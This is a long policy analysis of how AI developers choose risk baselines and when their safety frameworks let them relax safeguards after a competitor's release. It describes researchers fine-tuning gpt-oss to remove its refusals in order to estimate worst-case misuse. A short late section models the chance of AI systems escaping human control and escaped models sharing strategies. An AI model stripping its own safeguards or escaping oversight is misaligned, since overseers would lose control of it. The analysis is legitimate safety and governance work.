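Any baseline year is somewhat arbitrary, and OpenAI and Anthropic chose different ones, but the choice matters only if attackers' abilities changed much between the candidate years. For biology, the change from 2021 to 2023 was probably small. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic estimated that Claude 2 and similar models gave information related to catastrophic misuse but did not significantly raise the risk above that from search engines. The models sometimes provided information that was hard to find elsewhere, though too unreliably to be of much use. This was a company's judgement of its own model and its competitors', so it deserves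 some caution. If it was right, a 2026 model would show nearly the same uplift whether measured from 2021 or 2023.

A 2025 baseline would be harder to defend because it could already include much of the help that the threshold is supposed to detect. Williams and colleagues recount that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that year with stronger safeguards, it was still determining whether the model had definitively passed the threshold that required them. The best date is probably just before models began to give serious help, and that date may differ between biology and cybersecurity.

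A more serious problem is that other tools improve too. Search engines get better, scientists publish clearer protocols, and laboratory equipment becomes cheaper and easier to use. Suppose a novice succeeds 5% of the time with 2021 tools, 8% with today's tools but no AI, and 35% with today's tools and a new model. The rise since 2021 has two parts:

*(35 − 8) + (8 − 5) = 27 + 3 = 30*

AI accounts for 27 points of the rise and the other tools for 3, so attributing all 30 to the model would be a small error. But if today's tools without AI brought the novice to 20%, the tools would account for half of the rise. A developer could then restrict its model because of a danger that came partly from those tools, and even perfect safeguards on the model would leave the novice at 20%.

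Supporters can reply that the public is in more danger whatever the cause, so a model that adds to the danger should have stronger safeguards. That is a reasonable case for caution, but the result then measures all change since 2021, not just the uplift from AI. A better answer is to use today's tools without AI as the baseline, as Anthropic did in 2023 and California does for information. That baseline rises with ordinary technical progress but not with each model release. It is harder to apply now that search engines and laboratory software contain AI, and using a past year as the baseline avoids having to decide which of today's tools count as AI.

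Critics also say that a fixed early baseline becomes less relevant over time to the choice attackers face. Someone planning an attack in 2026 chooses among the tools of 2026, so what that person could have done in 2021 is a poor guide to the effect of releasing one more model. The critics are right about this, but a developer can use an early baseline to decide whether a model needs protection and a different baseline to decide how much protection is enough.

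Anthropic's 2024 policy used a comparison with a 2023 baseline to determine whether a model needed stronger safeguards. To show that those safeguards worked, testers had to find that attackers were very unlikely to consistently get information from the system that greatly increased their ability to cause catastrophic harm "relative to other available tools". This second test could defeat the purpose of the first. If "other available tools" includes a rival's unprotected model of similar ability, a system with weak safeguards might pass because it gives attackers little that they could not get from the rival's model.

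The hardest objection is that a fixed baseline can require safeguards that no longer make a difference. If an unprotected open-weight model already brings novices to 27%, strong safeguards on another model of the same ability may prevent few attacks, while biologists with legitimate questions still face refusals. OpenAI partly accepts this, since a separate clause lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them. Anthropic had committed to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did, but it changed this policy in 2026 for a broader reason. It argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

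This objection partly depends on treating rivals' behaviour as fixed. With the three equally capable models, each company could remove its safeguards without adding to the risk if the other two had already done so. If all three kept theirs, attackers would gain much less. A baseline that ignores rivals gives each company a reason to keep its safeguards while the others decide. Those safeguards may become useful again if a rival adds protections to its model or withdraws it. A developer cannot do either effectively with an open-weight model, because copies remain in circulation. If such a model gives attackers the same help, a comparison with 2021 can still show that the help is dangerous, but it cannot show that safeguards on another model would prevent it.

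## The case for measuring against what is already available

Supporters of a current baseline think a developer should base its decision to release a model on the difference the release would make. The developer has to compare what attackers could do with the model to what they could do without it, using every other tool they can get today. What attackers were able to do in 2021 is the same whether or not the model is released, so it cannot count for or against release.

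Suppose novice attackers would succeed 27% of the time with an unprotected model, up from 5% with 2021 tools. As in the earlier example, novices make 10 attempts a year and each success does $200 million of damage. Safeguards that keep attackers' success rate at what they could achieve with other tools would cost legitimate users $50 million a year in refused questions and delayed work. If attackers would succeed 14% of the time with the best other tool, the safeguards lower their success rate by 13 percentage points, which prevents an average of $260 million in damage a year. If attackers would instead use another developer's open-weight model and still succeed 27% of the time, the safeguards prevent no damage and still cost $50 million a year. The uplift since 2021 is 22 points in both cases, so measuring from a fixed early baseline doesn't show whether the safeguards would prevent any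 damage.

The losses are larger when the developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) describes what users would lose if the weights were withheld. Hospitals and banks can run an open-weight model without sending confidential data to its developer, and scientists can repeat an experiment after a company has retired the hosted model they used. Withholding weights to deny attackers a capability they already have removes these benefits without reducing the risk.

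Comparing a model with existing tools can also show where protection would work better. Kapoor and colleagues note that access to information might not be a major barrier to a biological attack, and that stronger interventions may be available at later steps. If the information is already public, the effort put into making one more model refuse might do more good at those later steps.

### How the idea developed

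Much of this reasoning comes from the debate about open-weight models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises an early policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and others, which advised readers to judge such models relative to closed models or pre-existing technologies. The February 2024 paper turned this advice into six steps, adapted from threat modelling in computer security, and applied them to two cases.

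| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images of real people without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups target people they know or public figures |
| 2. Existing risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools for finding flaws | Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
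| 3. Existing defences without open models | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can limit the spread of images |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of success with an open model | Widespread use; people with little skill can depict a specific person |
| 5. Ease of defending | The same models help defenders | Hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Released models will stay in use whatever later ones do |

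Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low in the first case and considerable in the second, so the method does not automatically favour release. Their judgment in the first case applies to early 2024, and they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

They also applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They said this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk. The finding also does not show that the risk is low. They added that their method cannot settle a release decision alone, because it has no way to weigh the benefits of release against the marginal risk and does not cover unforeseen dangers.

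Steps 2 and 3 use a world without any open models as the baseline. This counts all the risk that open models have added, including any that built up over several releases. Comparing a new image model with the open models already in circulation would leave out that accumulated risk and be much more lenient.

The more lenient comparison appears in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), which came out five months later. (NTIA, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, is part of the US Department of Commerce.) NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

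1. The risk is greater from a model with widely available weights than from a similar model without them.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from smaller or less capable AI models.
3. It comes from future open-weight models over and above those already released.

The third condition includes existing open models in the baseline because a restriction works best on models that are not yet released. NTIA also wanted to avoid stricter rules for open models than for alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. But it rejected the idea that distributing an unsafe open model is wise as long as equally unsafe systems exist.

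NTIA recommended that the government monitor open-weight models without mandating restrictions on them. According to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a summary of NTIA's report, this monitoring would include how long open models take to match the leading proprietary ones. That lag helps show what a restriction could achieve. If open models typically catch up within eight months, keeping a closed model's weights secret might protect the public from its new abilities for eight months.

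NTIA admitted that, under its approach, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after the release that the restriction should have prevented, because researchers mostly study models that are already public.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) try to turn the idea into a procedure for developers. They wrote it for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. They say a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible, and they set the level of scrutiny by comparing the model with the best closed models. A release that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One at about the same level needs standard evaluations, and one well below it needs only lighter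 measures.

Comparing a model with the best closed models can understate its risk, because those models have safeguards. Suppose a closed model would raise novices' success rate to 35% without safeguards, but only to 16% with them. An open-weight model that raises it to 25% looks well below the frontier, yet it increases the success rate available to attackers by 9 percentage points. The frontier also rises over time, so a model of fixed ability eventually qualifies for lighter scrutiny without becoming less dangerous.

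Tse and colleagues partly correct for this. They recommend lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, and they measure ability by what a well-resourced attacker could extract after modifying the weights. They also suspend any release that crosses certain "red lines", or unacceptable outcomes, regardless of how it compares with other models. Below those lines they suggest staged release, and give Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example. Vetted security partners tested it first, then the company widened access and finally published the weights.

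### Microsoft, Amazon and Meta

Three companies wrote comparisons with available alternatives into the safety frameworks they published in February 2025. Williams and colleagues reproduce the wording.

| Company (2025 wording) | Baseline | Difference that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | "Currently available tools and information", including open-weight models | "Marginal capability uplift", as part of a broader assessment |
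| Amazon | "Other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search" | "Material" uplift |
| Meta | Everything except "this particular model" | The model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario |

Microsoft is the clearest about whether its baseline includes AI models. It mentions open-weight models, which attackers can keep, though "currently available tools" might also cover models that a rival hosts and could withdraw. Amazon's only example of "existing tools" is internet search. If the term excludes other AI models, Amazon's baseline is today's world without AI, which is much closer to Anthropic's 2023 policy than to Microsoft's. Amazon's cyber threshold was still unclear on this point in January 2026.

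Meta's 2025 test was the hardest for a model to meet. A model reached the critical threshold only if the threat scenario would not occur without it. If two models were equally dangerous, neither could reach the threshold, because attackers could use the other. Even a model that made an attack five times as likely might not reach it if a few attackers could have succeeded without the model.

Meta has since changed its approach. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, announced in April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, relies mostly on whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario. A model that would do so if deployed is in the High tier and needs safeguards before deployment. The "uniquely enable" test remains only in one of the two routes to the Critical tier, for risks that Meta cannot mitigate in the planned deployment.

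The new framework also changes the baseline. It covers only outcomes that people cannot currently bring about with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. Several of the cyber scenarios compare the cost or time of an attack with what is feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities". On a natural reading, a rival's release can no longer take a Meta model out of the High tier. Meta still tests a "reference class" of comparable models, including other companies', and promises to publish the results, so readers will be able to compare Meta's models with other current models themselves.

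### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

The fullest published use of a current baseline is a study of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked whether gpt-oss would push biological and cyber capabilities beyond those of existing models, and how much an attacker could increase the models' capabilities by training them further.

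Testing gpt-oss only as released would have been misleading. It scored zero on a set of long questions about the stages of a biological attack because it refused to answer, but anyone with the weights can train a model to stop refusing. The researchers therefore trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to comply with harmful requests, as a capable attacker might, then trained versions of it to perform better in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could modify such a model but not build one from scratch.

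They compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get by bypassing its safeguards.

| Test of the further-trained gpt-oss | Against other open-weight models | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biological knowledge that is hard to look up | About equal to Kimi K2 | One point better |
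| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 | Worse |
| Long questions on biological attacks | No clear difference from any of the three | Worse |
| Troubleshooting experts' unpublished protocols | Significantly better | Worse |
| Four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit (average) | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 | About equal |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | No comparison | Worse |
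| Attacks on simulated networks | No comparison | Both at 0% without hints |

The further training helped considerably in biology, mostly because the model stopped refusing and used web browsing better. The model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. The training made little difference in cybersecurity because the original model had not refused the tasks and mostly failed for general reasons, such as using time and tools poorly.

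The two comparisons affected the release decision in different ways. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold in both areas. gpt-oss mostly scored lower than o3 even after the extra training, so it was probably below High too. For biology, that threshold uses 2021 tools as its baseline, so the comparison with o3 indirectly applied a fixed early baseline. The choice of closed model mattered because OpenAI was already treating its newer ChatGPT agent as High in biology, and a score below that model's would not have shown that gpt-oss was below the threshold.

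The comparison with open-weight models addressed marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because the company would have few ways to intervene once the weights were released. They concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability without substantially advancing the frontier. They left the final determination to OpenAI's wider process, but report that their findings contributed to the decision to release. Both comparisons favoured release, so it is unclear from the study which one OpenAI would have followed if they had conflicted, such as if gpt-oss had crossed the High threshold but only matched a model that anyone could already download.

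The comparison with open models probably errs on the side of caution. The researchers did not give the other models the same extra training, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models and may have overestimated what gpt-oss added. But they also warn that some results are uncertain by several percentage points, and that test scores don't measure other differences, such as how easy a model is to modify or how often it hallucinates. A small difference between two models' scores is therefore weak evidence that the difference in risk is small.

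### A current baseline that permits no worsening

European transport regulation has a stricter version of the current baseline. Williams and colleagues describe a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

Suppose a railway's existing signalling leads to three deaths a year. Under a rule of no worsening, a replacement is allowed to lead to three at most. If it leads to two, the limit for the next replacement is two, so the baseline moves only towards safety. In the example of the five AI models, the baseline moved towards danger because each release was allowed to add anything under 10 points. A current baseline does not have to allow any increase, and if it allows none, increases cannot accumulate.

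The rule fits AI less well in one respect. New signalling replaces the old, but older open-weight models remain available after a new one is released, and attackers can combine them with it.

It would also be very restrictive. A strict version would have blocked gpt-oss, given the finding that the model might add a small amount of biological capability. A developer could still release a model that was better at everything else if it kept dangerous knowledge at the existing level, perhaps by filtering that material out of the training data. Tse and colleagues consider such filtering one of the most durable defences for open weights. But when OpenAI cut several sets of biological training data for gpt-oss roughly in half, Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biological ability.

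A developer also could not prove that a new model adds exactly nothing, because tests have a margin of error. The rule would therefore need a small tolerance, such as 1 point. Ten releases could then add as much as 10 points in total, which is still far better than allowing each release to add 10 points.

### Objections and replies

Most advocates of current baselines now accept that small permitted increases can add up. Wallace and colleagues advise considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of open-weight releases could lead to High or Critical capability without any single large step. Tse and colleagues want developers to periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

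A supporter could also reply that no developer controls the total. If a company cancels a release that would add 2 points, the gains from everyone else's models remain, so the total is a matter for governments. NTIA similarly compared individual models with those already out and asked the government to watch the whole field. This division is reasonable if the government keeps track and can act in time. Once a model's weights are open, though, the government can restrict only later models, so it would have to act before the total became unacceptable, on evidence that may not exist until after release.

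Critics also object that a current baseline lets the most careless developer set the standard for everyone. Supporters answer that the careless release did change what attackers can do, and that pretending otherwise protects nobody. They are right about the effect of one more release, but that is a poor reason to stop regarding the ability as dangerous. Their argument is also only as strong as the evidence that attackers can get the earlier model and will continue to have access to it. That evidence is stronger for a downloadable model than for one that a rival developer hosts.

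The objection that developers don't know what is available applies to some extent even to open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis of gpt-oss, so the comparison on those four tests left them out. The baseline had therefore changed before OpenAI published the study. Developers can reduce the problem by repeating the comparison just before release and giving the best alternatives the same extra training as their own model. The extra training is expensive, and Wallace and colleagues said they lacked the capacity to do it for every model.

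Availability also varies between attackers. Tse and colleagues point out that running and modifying the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which a lone novice is unlikely to have. A smaller model with the same biological knowledge could therefore help a novice a great deal, even if a professional team would gain nothing from it. This difference in access might disappear quickly, because one skilled group can remove a large model's safeguards and share the result. Until that happens, the developer needs a separate baseline and a separate estimate of uplift for each kind of attacker.

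## Lowering safeguards when a competitor has released a similar model

A developer can leave its capability thresholds where they are, whatever competitors release, and still relax the safeguards that a threshold requires once a competitor has crossed it without comparable protection. OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted clauses of this kind, and Google DeepMind has had looser ones. (Microsoft, Amazon and Meta instead made existing tools or models part of how they judge whether a model is dangerous in the first place.)

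The earlier example used a 2021 baseline of 5% and a limit of 10 points above it. A model that brings novices to 27% crosses that threshold even if a competitor has already released an equally capable model without safeguards. The developer has to admit that its model is dangerous, but it can argue that strong safeguards would prevent few attacks.

### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI put its clause in section 4.3 of the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. Before using it, the company has to "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a system with High or Critical capability, without safeguards comparable to the ones OpenAI has committed to. It may then adjust its own safeguards in that capability area, so a competitor's careless release in cybersecurity would not justify weaker safeguards in biology. The adjustment has to meet three conditions:

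1. OpenAI judges that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. OpenAI publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
3. OpenAI keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

The first condition tests marginal risk against present conditions. "Severe harm" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so an increase in smaller harms would not count against the adjustment. OpenAI doesn't define a "meaningful" increase.

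The third condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but the protection it guarantees depends on the competitor's safeguards. If the competitor has published a model's weights and anyone can remove its refusals, almost any safeguards on a hosted model would be more protective.

The clause also covers Critical capability, for which OpenAI's normal rule is to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. On a plain reading, OpenAI could relax that rule too, but it would struggle to show that doing so left the overall risk unchanged.

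Competitors' models can influence OpenAI's decisions without this clause. Section 4.2 includes "baseline risk from other deployments" among the factors OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The group assesses this risk from other companies' models and public evidence about their safeguards, but the framework does not explain how it should affect the judgement. If the group concluded that weaker safeguards were sufficient because competitors had already raised the baseline risk, OpenAI would arguably not be adjusting its requirements, so the three conditions would not apply.

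Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. In its own summary, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it left out the clause's other conditions.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, has no clause like section 4.3 of the *Preparedness Framework*. Under the governance framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that sufficiently reduce the risk. OpenAI uses both frameworks, so safeguards relaxed under section 4.3 would presumably still have to satisfy the newer one. Section 4.3 may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version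 of the *Preparedness Framework* was on the way.

### Anthropic's clause and its replacement

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for weaker restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The example, according to Williams and colleagues, was a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, which AI would help to stop. Anthropic would have relaxed them only in consultation with government authorities, and because the world might need its AI for defence, not because the restrictions had become useless.

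In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the policy's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Its reason was that its own contribution to the risk "would be small". If it did lower them, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The May 2025 version kept this clause.

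Anthropic's clause was more permissive than OpenAI's in two ways. Anthropic could act on a forecast that a competitor would soon cross a threshold, and it did not promise to stay more protective than that competitor. Anthropic also took the increase in risk to be small because of the competitor's behaviour, whereas OpenAI has to check that it is small. But Anthropic promised to press for regulation, and OpenAI did not.

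By version 3.4 (July 2026), Anthropic had replaced the clause with an appendix of three commitments about competitors. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that can automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay development and deployment as needed while its lead lasts |
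| All competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make that case | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| At least one competitor is close and has weak safeguards | No specific commitment |

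The last row is not in the appendix, but it follows from the others. It describes when the old clause would have allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards. Anthropic no longer needs that permission for highly capable models, because its full recommendations for that level of ability no longer bind the company when it acts alone. It says it would strongly consider a pause even in cases the appendix does not cover. Its commitment to keep its existing protections against known chemical and biological weapons does not depend on what competitors do.

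The change also reverses the burden of proof. OpenAI keeps its safeguards in place if it can't find out what a competitor has done, because section 4.3 then doesn't apply. If Anthropic can't find out, it has no duty to delay, because it lacks the "strong evidence" that would trigger the second commitment in the table. Anthropic concedes that it will often have too little information to tell which situation it is in.

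If Anthropic finds that the risk from the whole industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own contribution is small, it has to publish what it knows about competitors' abilities and safeguards and how this affected its decision. It also has to describe the benefits of continuing and what it did to encourage regulation. When this small contribution is a major part of the justification, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, have to approve the risk report as well as the chief executive.

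The 2024 clause already allowed an exception. Anthropic leaves this out when it describes its previous policy as a commitment that held whatever other developers did.

### Google DeepMind's security levels

According to Williams and colleagues, Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, did not mention competitors in this way. In the second, published in February 2025, the company said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This clause was broader than OpenAI's or Anthropic's because it could apply before any competitor had released a dangerous model.

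The company removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower version for security. The narrower version let the company adjust its recommended security levels if a model was not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. The company also noted that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

The argument for lowering safeguards is strongest for security, because a thief has little reason to steal a model's weights if an equally capable model is free to download. It is weaker if "publicly available" includes models that anyone can use through a website but whose weights remain secret. A company can block dangerous requests to a model it hosts, but not requests to a stolen copy.

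### Why developers want this option

OpenAI justifies its clause by saying that a competitor's unprotected model would limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could reduce the risk. This is also the argument for a current baseline, but OpenAI applies it only after a model has crossed the threshold.

Williams and colleagues suspect a second motive, which none of the frameworks states. Safeguards take money and time, and a company may not want to spend either if its competitors don't. For example, Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI has since been more open about competition. According to InfoCom's December report, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI argues that shared standards would let developers continue to build more capable models without putting the more careful developers at a disadvantage.

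Keeping safeguards in place may be less of a disadvantage than it looks. Williams and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, protect a company after an incident, and prepare it for future regulation. These benefits would shrink if customers could not tell which company had the better safeguards.

### Three judgements about a competitor

According to Williams and colleagues, a company that wants to lower its safeguards because a competitor has released a similar model must judge whether that model has crossed the threshold, whether its safeguards are really weaker, and whether matching them would leave the total risk about the same. They found that companies' frameworks did not explain how to make any of these judgements.

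The danger in the first judgement is that a company will overestimate the other model, because public reports on it can be unreliable. Companies can reduce this problem by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. A shared measure would also help, but a good one is hard to find. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants to base industry-wide limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning.

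A company that compares its safeguards with a competitor's risks underestimating the competitor's. Competitors may keep some safeguards secret, and a tester who sees only the model's answers can miss others. Two companies may also get equal protection from different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that companies appear to lack rigorous ways to evaluate even their own safeguards. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its competitor depends on this comparison, so OpenAI could unknowingly break the promise if it overrates its own safeguards.

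A company with many competitors is more likely to trigger the clause by mistake, because one competitor that appears unprotected is enough. Suppose a company examines five well-protected competitors and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that any given one is unprotected. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Commercial pressure could increase that chance, because the company benefits from the mistake.

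### When misuse risk would stay the same

Even if the first two judgements are correct, the third depends on how attackers behave. Williams and colleagues identify three conditions for the risk of misuse to stay the same when a company lowers its safeguards to match an equally capable model:

- Attackers know that the other model would help them.
- They can switch to it with little difficulty.
- They gain nothing from using the two models together.

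They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely. An attacker may not know that a competitor's model exists or what it can do. Switching is probably easy in most cases, but moving from a hosted chatbot to an open-weight model can require computing power and technical skill. An attacker who already uses a well-known assistant might stay with it and fail.

Suppose five companies have equally capable models, each of which would bring a novice's success rate to 27% without safeguards. One company releases its model unprotected, and the other four have safeguards that hold attackers to 14%. Out of 100 attackers, 60 use the unprotected model and 10 stay with each of the others. The average success rate is

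*(60 × 27% + 40 × 14%) ÷ 100 = 21.8%*

If one of the four careful companies removes its safeguards, the success rate of its 10 attackers rises from 14% to 27%, and the average rises by 1.3 points. At the earlier figures of 10 attempts a year and $200 million of damage from each success, this adds $26 million a year in expected damage. The company would have found no increase if it had assumed that every attacker it refused would use the unprotected model.

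The third condition fails if models have different strengths. Williams and colleagues cite *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), which found that attackers can do harm by combining models even if each is safe alone. For instance, an attacker could give the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task to a capable model with strong safeguards, and the openly harmful parts to a weaker model with none.

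Suppose a novice who uses two unprotected models together succeeds 32% of the time. When the first careful company removes its safeguards, the 60 attackers already using the unprotected model can add a second. Their success rate rises by 5 points, which raises the average by another 3 points. The company's decision now adds 4.3 points instead of 1.3, mostly by helping people who already had an unprotected model.

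These conditions allow some adjustments. If a well-known open-weight model were easy to run and clearly better at everything relevant to an attack, a second model might add very little. But the company would need evidence about attackers' knowledge and habits, which tests of the two models cannot provide.

### Accidents and loss of control

The argument from substitution is about people who look for help with an attack, but accidents can happen without anyone looking for a dangerous model. Williams and colleagues give the examples of chatbots that worsen a user's mental health, assist a suicide attempt or give harmful medical advice. If a second company weakens its protections against these harms, its users are exposed as well as the first company's, and the total harm grows with the number of people exposed. The frameworks containing OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses concentrate on much larger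 harms than these individual cases, but the same problem arises with loss of control.

If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second with an independent 1% chance nearly doubles the chance that at least one escapes, to 1.99%. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might interact, for example by exchanging code and strategies, which could make the risk more than double. The chances might also be correlated, because developers use similar techniques. The second model would add less risk if both would escape for the same reason and in the same circumstances, but there is no general reason to expect it to add none.

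OpenAI's clause covers all three areas that the framework tracks, including AI self-improvement, where one danger is that people lose control of the system. Strong safeguards on OpenAI's own model would reduce the chance of that model escaping even if a competitor's model had none. A clause limited to misuse would fit the justification better.

Critics of marginal risk make the same point about biological research. If a careless laboratory has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, the chance over a year is 11.4%. A second, equally careless laboratory raises the yearly chance to 21.4%, and it could not excuse its carelessness by pointing to the first. Williams and colleagues observe that biosecurity experts do sometimes consider the added risk of work with a virus relatively low if several laboratories already have it, but those laboratories operate under strict regulation.

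### How safeguards could erode

Williams and colleagues describe two ways competitor clauses could weaken safety across the industry. In the first, one company drops its safeguards and the others quickly follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage. In the second, companies make separate small reductions over a longer period, and nobody notices the total reduction.

After the first of the five companies releases its unprotected model, each of the other four can calculate that removing its own safeguards would raise the average success rate by 1.3 percentage points, and might regard that as too small to matter. If all four remove their safeguards, the rate rises from 21.8% to 27%, which adds $104 million a year in expected damage.

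OpenAI's third condition would limit how far safeguards could fall, because a company that followed it could not make its safeguards weaker than those of the least protective competitor. But that competitor could lower the limit further by weakening its own safeguards. OpenAI's clause also does not require the company to restore its safeguards if the competitor later strengthens its own.

Some critics object to the whole approach on moral grounds, because "everyone else is doing it" is rarely an excuse for endangering people. They also doubt that one company's contribution is negligible when there are so few frontier developers. If ten similar developers together created a 10% chance of catastrophe, each one's equal share would be about 1 percentage point, which is still a very high risk. Each developer's marginal contribution could be much smaller, as in the example of the three superintelligence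 developers, but that is a poor reason for all ten to continue.

Developers can reply that their justification for building advanced models is that their participation improves the odds of a good outcome, for example through safety research, not that it adds little risk. That may be a good reason to keep building the models, but it is not a reason to weaken their safeguards.

How hard it is to stop the erosion depends on what companies want. If each would rather relax its safeguards whatever the others do, as in a prisoner's dilemma, promises will not be enough and somebody has to enforce a common standard. But the risk might be so large that each would prefer to be careful as long as the others were too, as in a stag hunt. The companies then mainly need assurance about one another. Anthropic's second commitment in the table suits this case because it promises strong protection if all its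 close competitors provide it. However, one careless or secretive competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the commitment.

### Legal responsibility

A company could also be liable for harm that its own safeguards would not have prevented. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. None of the mines protected him, but precautions at any one mine would have made no difference, because the other four would still have exposed him. Courts in some jurisdictions would nevertheless hold every mine liable, because the usual test, whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct, would excuse them all.

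The analogy works best when several models contribute to the same harm. Williams and colleagues give the example of someone using more than one model to make sexual images of a real person. The analogy works less well if an attacker uses only one company's model, because the other companies never exposed the victim to anything. Williams and colleagues have not done a full legal analysis, and the result would vary by jurisdiction.

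A company that lowers its safeguards may be in a worse legal position than one that never had them. By introducing the safeguards, it showed that it knew about the risk, so it would struggle to argue later that any resulting harm was unforeseeable. The public acknowledgement in OpenAI's second condition would be further evidence that it knew about the risk.

### What the EU Code of Practice allows

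The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet their obligations under the EU AI Act. It separates safety measures, which limit what a model does and what users can do with it, from security measures, which protect the model from theft. Williams and colleagues conclude that the Code appears to let developers compare their models with open models when deciding on security measures (Commitment 6). They find it less clear whether a developer may use competitors' models to justify weaker safety measures (Commitment 5).

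The distinction makes sense because an open-weight model of similar ability gives people less reason to steal a closed one, but a hosted model can still help the people who already use it. The security comparison is also easier to verify, because anyone can download the open model and test it.

The Code also has a comparison for models that are "similarly safe or safer". OpenAI cites it in explaining when it will update its reports on models under the Code. OpenAI reviews its most capable models every six months but will not consider an update necessary for a model that qualifies. Used this way, the comparison lets a company avoid repeating paperwork but does not permit it to remove safeguards.

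### Whether developers have used these clauses

Anthropic's changelog, which runs to July 2026, records no use of its former clause. Anthropic also wrote in that version that careless competitors were not yet setting the pace for careful ones. OpenAI would have to publicly acknowledge any adjustment under section 4.3, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* does not mention one. This is limited evidence, because competitors' models could have influenced OpenAI's judgements under section 4.2 without any announcement.

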